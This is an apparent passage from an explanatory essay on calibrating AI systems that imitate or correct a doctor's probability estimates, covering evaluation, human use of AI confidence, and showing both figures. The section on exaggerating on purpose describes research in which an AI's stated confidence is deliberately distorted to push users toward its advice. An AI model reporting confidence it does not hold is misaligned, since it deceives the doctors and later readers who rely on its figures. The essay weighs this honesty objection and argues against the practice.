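Developers often do something similar when a disease is rare, by weighting the data so that ill and healthy patients count equally. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* includes a Brier reward that balances successes and failures in this way. For the 1,000 patients, w would be 5.25, and the model would learn to output 89% and 22% instead of 60% and 5%. The developer would reproduce the pneumonia doctor's error almost exactly without using any of her judgments.

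### Few, biased and outdated outcomes

The accuracy of a correction depends on how many diagnoses it is based on. With all 1,000 patients, the hospital can estimate fairly well what number to divide the doctor's odds by, to between about 4 and 7. With only 100, the estimate could easily be anywhere from 3 to 11. For a rare disease, the hospital may have to pool cases with other hospitals.

If the hospital trains only on patients the doctor chose to X-ray, a proper scoring rule rewards the model for matching the rate among those patients, which can be far too high for the rest. Testing a random sample of the others solves this, as it does when measuring the doctor's calibration, but the hospital has to keep sampling this way after the system is in use. Otherwise, as the system rates more patients as low-risk, doctors will test fewer of them, and the hospital will stop finding out whether its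 low estimates are right.

The correction also becomes outdated when the population changes. Suppose the share of patients with pneumonia rises from 16% to 30%, and the doctor still judges as if it were 50%. The hospital should now divide her odds by 70/30, or about 2.3, which turns her 90% estimate into 79%. It can do this as soon as it knows the new rate, without waiting to rebuild her calibration table. But if she has heard about the outbreak and already raised her estimates, this adjustment would count the outbreak twice.

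A model trained only on charts and diagnoses can lose what the doctor noticed in person. To prevent this, the hospital can include her estimate in the regression along with the facts in the chart:

corrected log-odds = α × her log-odds + β + contribution of the chart

If α stays well above zero, her estimate contains something that the chart does not, and the system should keep using it.

On the night shift, however, the figure comes from a model that imitates the doctor, so the hospital has to fit the correction to the model's figures. When a model without access to the patients' lung sounds gave a 90% chance of illness, only 16% of those patients were ill. A correction fitted to the doctor's figures would put their chance at 60%.

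## How to test the system, alone and with the people who use it

Either system needs two scores, both computed on patients whose records were not used to train it. The first is its distance from the doctor, the average gap between its probability and hers for the same patient. The second is its Brier score against the diagnoses. A faithful copy of the pneumonia doctor should have a distance of 0 and a Brier score of 0.122. The corrected system should have a distance of 0.18, the size of her average error, and a Brier score of 0.086.

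| System | For the 200 | For the 800 | Distance from the doctor | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful copy | 90% | 20% | 0 | 0.122 |
| Corrected system | 60% | 5% | 0.18 | 0.086 |
| Model of her verdicts | about 100% | about 0% | 0.18 | 0.120 |
| The same figure for everyone | 16% | 16% | 0.18 | 0.134 |

Distance from the doctor is not enough to identify a good correction, because three of these systems are equally far from her and only one of them is a good correction. The Brier score alone is also inadequate, since it is nearly the same for the faithful copy and the model of her verdicts.

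Two hundred new patients should be enough for the test. With that many, the difference of 0.036 between the faithful copy and the corrected system has a standard error of about 0.010, so the test is unlikely to miss it. With 50, the standard error is 0.021, and the test could easily miss the improvement. In practice, even a perfect copy will have a distance above 0, because the doctor's own answers vary when she judges the same chart twice.

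### Cases that expose a bad system

Averages can hide the errors that matter most. Suppose an economist is well calibrated on 95% of questions and 30 percentage points too high on the rest. A copy that reproduces none of those errors but otherwise matches the economist will differ from the economist's probabilities by only 1.5 points on average. The developer should therefore set aside the kinds of cases the expert gets wrong and score them separately.

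He has to choose the patients by kind, not by outcome. If he tested only the 80 healthy patients the doctor gave 90%, a system that gave every patient 0% would get a perfect Brier score of 0, while the corrected system would get 0.36.

The developer can use pairs of charts to test how the system handles facts that only the expert saw. In the first set of pairs, one chart records crackling in the lungs and the other records clear lungs, and the system should give them different probabilities. In the second set, the developer deletes the line about the lungs and runs each chart ten times. A system that gives 90% on one run and 20% on the next is inventing the missing finding. If the charts contain nothing else that separates the patients, a faithful copy should consistently give the expert's average of 34%, and a corrected system should consistently give 16%.

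Forecasts can be badly calibrated for subgroups even when they are right overall. If the true rate among the 200 is 75% for smokers and 50% for the rest, as in the earlier example, the corrected 60% is 15 points too low for smokers and 10 points too high for the others. Fixing this would improve the overall Brier score by only 0.003, so the developer would not notice the problem unless he looked at smokers separately. He should list the subgroups in advance, because if he checks 20 of them, about one will be off by at least two standard errors by chance.

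Another set of cases changes only the stakes. For example, the system puts a patient's chance of pneumonia at 15%, and then a note is added to his chart that he reacts badly to antibiotics, which doubles the harm of treating him. The treatment threshold rises from 10% to 18%, so the system should stop recommending treatment, but its probability should stay at 15%. If the probability falls, the system has mixed a preference into a belief. The doctor should also judge both versions of each case, because if her probabilities change with the stakes, a faithful copy's should too.

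Finally, the hospital needs to keep testing the system after it is in use. In the outbreak described earlier, 79% of the patients the doctor puts at 90% would have pneumonia. A corrected system that still gave those patients 60% would be 19 points too low, and about 30 of them would be enough to reveal the error. If the doctor learns from her results, her judgments will also change, and a copy trained on last year's will no longer match them.

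The developer should write down before testing which results would count as failure.

| Test | Counts against a faithful copy | Counts against a corrected system |
|---|---|---|
| Kinds of case she gets wrong | Its figures are closer to the truth than to hers | It repeats her figures, or overshoots the true rate |
| Facts only she saw | It ignores a finding she would use, or invents one | The same, or it scores worse than her recalibrated figures |
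| Subgroups | It matches her on average but not for, say, patients with asthma | Its figures are wrong for a group listed in advance |
| Only the stakes change | Its probability moves when hers does not, or the reverse | Its probability moves |
| Later cases | Its distance from her new judgments grows | Its figures no longer match new diagnoses |

### Whether people use the correction

A system can pass all of these tests and still do no good, because a doctor may read its figure and carry on as before. The hospital therefore also has to score the probabilities people give and the decisions they make after seeing the figure.

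Suppose the pneumonia doctor examines her patients, sees the corrected figures and moves halfway toward them. She ends up at 75% for the 200 and 12.5% for the 800. Her Brier score improves from 0.122 to 0.095, which is three-quarters of the possible gain, because halving an error divides its square by four. But 12.5% is above her 10% threshold, so she still prescribes antibiotics to all 1,000 patients. A trial would have to measure both her probabilities and her prescriptions to show that the system improved the first without changing the second.

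People often do move only part of the way. Caplin, Deming and colleagues (2024), in *The ABC's of Who Benefits from Working with AI*, asked 732 people to judge from 160 photographs whether someone was over 21. A random two-thirds of them saw a calibrated AI's probability for half of the photographs. The AI was more accurate than about 94% of the people working alone, and participants knew it was better than the average person. It raised their accuracy by 6.9 percentage points, from about 65.5%. Even so, 68% of those who had its help did worse than they would have done by following it.

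People who were bad at the task and knew it gained the most. Among people of equal ability, those whose calibration was one standard deviation better gained an extra 1.4 points, about a fifth of the average benefit. Overconfident people lost more on photographs where the AI was right, and underconfident people lost more on photographs where it was wrong. Caplin and colleagues did not change anyone's calibration, so some other trait of well-calibrated people could explain part of this.

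That result is a problem for the pneumonia doctor, who is overconfident only about the 200, because she may resist the correction most on those.

Displaying the AI's confidence does not reliably help. In an experiment in *Are You Really Sure?* (2024), it made people follow both the AI's wrong answers and its right answers less often, and their performance did not improve.

Doctors also have trouble judging when to rely on an AI. In *Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2026), doctors diagnosed 30 artificial patients, first alone and then with a simulated AI's suggestion and confidence. After each case, they learned the right answer and rated their trust in the AI. When their trust was high, they accepted 26% of its wrong diagnoses, compared with 8% when it was lower. When their trust was low, they rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses, compared with 40% otherwise. The researchers then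 had the AI argue against its own suggestion when trust was high and for it when trust was low. Across their experiments with doctors and laypeople, this reduced misplaced reliance by up to 38%.

A hospital's trial should run long enough for doctors' trust in the system to rise and fall, because a doctor who sees it fail on her second patient may ignore it for the next twenty.

Asking doctors to think about whether the AI is right may not be enough to improve their diagnoses. Sakamoto, Harada and Shimizu (2024), in *Facilitating Trust Calibration in Artificial Intelligence–Driven Diagnostic Decision Support Systems*, gave 20 physicians written cases with an AI's list of ten possible diagnoses. Half also had to say whether the correct diagnosis was on the list. This half diagnosed 41.5% of cases correctly, compared with 46% for the other half. With so few physicians, the data are compatible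 with anything from a benefit of about 4 percentage points to a harm of about 13. But the physicians who had to judge the list were right about it only 61.5% of the time, so their judgments were a poor guide to when to trust it.

### When a calibrated figure misleads

People can use calibrated figures badly for reasons other than stubbornness. In *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023) prove that a perfectly calibrated AI can make it impossible for a sensible person to decide as well as the available information allows. "Sensible" here means that if a person would treat a patient at given levels of her own confidence and the AI's, she would still treat if either level were higher.

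In an invented example, an AI reads the charts of 400 patients and gives half of them a 5% chance of pneumonia and the other half 8%. Both figures are correct on average. A doctor has also examined the patients and is worried about some of them.

| | AI gives 5% (200 patients) | AI gives 8% (200 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor is worried | 7 of 50 ill (14%) | 9 of 100 ill (9%) |
| Doctor is not worried | 3 of 150 ill (2%) | 7 of 100 ill (7%) |

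With a threshold of 10%, she should treat only those patients who worry her and to whom the AI gives 5%. But if she treats them, she will surely also treat, wrongly, the patients who worry her and to whom it gives 8%. This pattern could arise if the charts in the 8% group already record the signs that worry her, so that her worry adds little to the AI's figure, while in the 5% group her worry comes from something the chart leaves out.

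The remedy is to calibrate the AI separately for each level of the person's own confidence. The doctor first states whether she is worried, and the system then gives 14%, 9%, 7% or 2%. She can then treat everyone above 10%. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez prove that this calibration lets a sensible person decide as well as possible, or nearly as well if the calibration is approximate.

The pneumonia doctor's corrected system already works this way when she uses it, because it starts from her own figure. But its probabilities may not be right for a colleague who has examined the patient and formed a different opinion.

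The same two researchers tested the idea with a card game in *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making* (2025). In the game, 703 people saw 21 cards from a pile of 65 and guessed whether a card drawn from the pile was red or black. They then saw an AI's probability and could change their guess. The AI was perfectly calibrated in three of the groups, but the researchers varied how well its probabilities fitted with people's own confidence by biasing which cards each group saw. Where the fit was worst, a person could in effect meet the situation in the table above, in which the person's and the AI's confidence were both higher but the chance of red was up to 20 points lower.

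When people's first guess was a bad one, they were at least 15 percentage points more likely to switch to the best guess in the groups with a better fit. But these groups had also seen differently biased cards, so the difference may not be due to the fit alone. A fourth group gives a cleaner comparison, because it saw cards biased in the same way as the worst group, but the researchers had recalibrated the AI's figures to people's confidence, using data from 302 other players. The recalibration raised the share of best final guesses by about 2 percentage points. The evidence for that gain was strong when people's first guess was good and weak when it was bad. Because the gain is small, a hospital should not expect this adjustment alone to solve the problem.

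### Exaggerating on purpose

If people give advice too little weight, a system could compensate by overstating its confidence. *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration* (Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou, 2022) tested this on four tasks: dating paintings, recognising American cities in photographs, detecting sarcasm and guessing people's incomes. Participants marked their answer and confidence on a slider, saw the advice, and could then move the slider. The "AI" advice was the average of earlier participants' answers, which was about 80% accurate and roughly calibrated.

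People changed their response only about half of the time. The researchers trained one small neural network to predict whether a person would respond to a piece of advice and another to predict how far the person would move. They then searched for the distortion of the advice that would make people's final answers most accurate. With A as the log-odds of the original advice, the distorted advice had log-odds of:

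sign(A) × (α × |A| + β)

This never changes which answer the advice favours. A positive β sets a minimum confidence, and an α above 1 scales up the rest. The best distortion made the advice considerably more confident than its accuracy justified.

For each task, the researchers randomly gave 50 new American participants either the original or the distorted advice. Accuracy rose in nearly all the tasks. Among British participants, who did only the painting and city tasks, the distorted advice improved final accuracy by 5.2 percentage points more than the original advice did. Most of this came from the paintings, where the gain was 8.5 points. The overall improvement is unlikely to be due to chance.

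The conditions favoured exaggeration, though. The advice was better than most participants' own judgment, so almost anything that made them follow it would have helped. None of them were experts at the task, and they did not learn during the experiment whether the advice was right.

Nizri, Azaria and colleagues (2025), in *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?*, distorted probabilities for a different reason. Psychologists have found that people making choices tend to treat small probabilities as larger than they are, and large ones as smaller. A standard formula for the perceived probability is:

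perceived p = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

At γ = 0.71, the researchers' value for Americans, a stated 5% feels like about 11%, so a doctor with a 10% threshold might treat all 800 after reading the corrected figure. To make the figure feel like 5%, the system would have to state about 1.6%.

In their experiments, 150 people used rain forecasts to decide whether to cancel an outing, and 175 used predictions of repayment to decide on loans. Calibrating the model hardly changed how closely people's decisions followed its predictions, but calibrating it and then distorting the predictions to offset the formula made decisions follow them more closely. People's stated trust was about the same either way. The experiments show only that people followed the model more, which is dangerous unless its predictions are more accurate than their own judgment.

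In a later experiment, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (*Too Sure for Our Own Good*, 2026) gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles and advice from a simulated AI that was right half of the time. The advice raised their accuracy by 20 percentage points when the AI's confidence was high for right answers and low for wrong ones, but by only 2 points when that pattern was reversed. This result is compatible with the case for exaggeration, because reversing confidence is much more damaging than inflating it. The distortion that Vodrahalli and colleagues used preserved the order of confidence levels, so users could still tell good advice from doubtful advice. Together, the findings suggest that this order matters more than the exact size of the confidence levels.

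### The honesty objection

Vodrahalli and colleagues concede that their system can mislead users, and they do not recommend it for practical use. A system that reports 30% when its best estimate is 60% is giving false information. A doctor who relies on it has not agreed to this, and if she found out, she would have good reason to distrust all its other outputs.

The reply is that the doctor's final belief is what counts. If her own figure is 90% and she always moves halfway to the system's, an honest 60% leaves her at 75%, while a false 30% brings her to 60%. On this view the exaggeration offsets a known distortion in the listener, and it no more deceives her than raising your voice deceives someone who is hard of hearing.

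The comparison is weak because the listener knows why the speaker is shouting. If the hospital told the doctor that it had exaggerated the figure to overcome her resistance, she would presumably allow for that, and the method would stop working.

The method can also mislead other people. A junior doctor who takes the 30% at face value will be 30 points too low, and anyone who later reads it in the patient's notes may be too. For the 800, the method cannot work. Even a probability of 0% would only bring the doctor from 20% to 10%, and to bring her to 5% the system would have to give minus 10%.

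The probability the system reports should be its honest estimate. A hospital that wants to be more persuasive can honestly do so by showing the doctor that 80 of the last 200 patients she gave a 90% chance of pneumonia did not have it, or by telling her that it recommends against treatment and why. These approaches may move her less than an exaggerated number would, but they give her evidence she can examine and do not harm the next reader.

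### Users change as they use a system

People who see outcomes quickly can learn to discount a miscalibrated AI. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) asked 200 people to predict whether an AI's answers were right, using only its stated confidence. After each of 50 trials, they learned whether the AI's answer was right. With an overconfident AI, their accuracy rose from 55% in the first ten trials to 87% in the last ten, about as high as with an AI whose confidence was not distorted. When high confidence meant that the AI was probably wrong, many people never adjusted. In the last 20 trials, 44% were still right no more than 60% of the time.

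This is another problem for deliberate exaggeration, because users who see the results will learn to discount it. It is also mildly encouraging for faithful copies, since colleagues might learn to read the copy's 90% as 60%. But the experiment made the pattern easy to learn and gave the answer immediately, which rarely happens on a night shift.

Users' confidence in their own judgment can change too. In *As Confidence Aligns* (2025), Li, Yang and colleagues had 270 people guess from a profile whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. They judged 40 profiles alone, then 40 with an AI that stated its confidence, then 40 more alone. The AI's confidence averaged 80%, which matched its accuracy. Without its help, people were right 64% of the time.

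People's confidence in their own answers moved closer to the AI's while they worked with it, and stayed closer after the AI was gone. Their accuracy did not change. While working with the AI, 201 of the 270 participants were overconfident but less confident than the AI, so moving further toward its confidence made their calibration worse. The drift was weaker among people who learned after each answer whether they had been right. Every participant worked with the AI at some point, so practice alone may have caused some of the change. Still, a well-calibrated AI can apparently make its users overconfident, because they take on its confidence without becoming as accurate.

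A system that corrects an expert's figures can lead her to change her estimates, which puts the correction out of date. Suppose that after a year of seeing 60% beside her 90%, the pneumonia doctor starts to write 75% for the same kind of patient. The line fitted to her old figures turns 75% into about 35%, so the system now corrects an error that she has already half corrected herself. The hospital should have her write her own figure before she sees the system's, and should refit the correction regularly. This keeps the correction in line with her current habits, but the hospital can no longer treat her figures as an opinion independent of the system.

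### Showing both figures

The third option was to report both probabilities: "You would say 90%; of cases like this, 60% turn out to be pneumonia." This shows the doctor her own error when it matters. But a reader who sees both numbers may average them to 75%, which is 15 points too high.

Nobody seems to have published a trial of exactly this format. The closest is *Who Should I Trust* (Ma, Lei and colleagues, 2023), which also had participants guess incomes. Each participant first judged 20 people alone. The system inferred rules from those answers, and the participant could edit the rules to match how he or she really decided. For each new case, the system estimated how likely the participant was to be right by applying the rules to similar cases with known answers. One group saw this estimate beside the AI's own chance of being right, with a sentence stating which was higher.

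| What people saw | Final accuracy |
|---|---|
| No AI | 72.1% |
| AI's answer and its confidence | 72.0% |
| Both chances of being right, with the AI's answer | 75.8% |
| AI's answer first if the AI was likelier to be right; otherwise only after their own | 76.7% |
| AI's answer only if the AI was likelier to be right, with an explanation of its reasoning every time | 75.4% |

The AI alone was right 70% of the time. People's accuracy was almost 4 percentage points higher when they saw both chances than when they saw only the AI's confidence, but with about 59 people in each group, this difference could be random (p = 0.078). The evidence for changing the order in which people saw things is stronger (p = 0.027).

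Comments from the group that saw both chances may explain why the effect was not larger. About a third followed whichever side had the higher figure, but a quarter ignored the figures, and 23% doubted that a system could estimate their ability. One participant objected that the AI knew nothing about them. The hospital could answer that objection better than the experimenters did, because its 60% comes from counting the doctor's own patients. But the participants were laypeople with little at stake, and Ma and colleagues caution that their method may not work for experts.

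It is probably worth copying the order in which the doctor writes her figure before the system shows her the record: "You wrote 90%. Of the last 200 patients you put at 90%, 120 had pneumonia." She cannot dismiss the first number as a guess about her, because she has just written it. On the night shift, the reader is a different doctor, and the first number comes from a model of someone who has not seen the patient. The 90% is then more likely to anchor the reader than to inform him, which is a reason to show him only the corrected figure.

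The hospital could run the missing trial itself. It would randomly assign doctors to see no figure, the corrected figure alone, or both figures, after writing down their own. It should randomize doctors rather than patients, because the drift in confidence suggests that what a doctor sees for one patient will affect how she judges the next. The trial would therefore need many doctors, and more patients per doctor would not make up for having too few. For each group, the hospital would record the final probabilities, prescriptions and diagnoses. It would also separately score the patients about whom the doctor knew a decisive fact missing from the chart.

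Showing both figures should work best for those patients, since it reminds the doctor that her judgment may contain something the correction lacks. If her final probabilities for them are no better than when she sees the corrected figure alone, and her probabilities for everyone else are worse, then seeing her original estimate only gives her an excuse to keep it. The hospital should then show only the corrected figure and keep hers on file.
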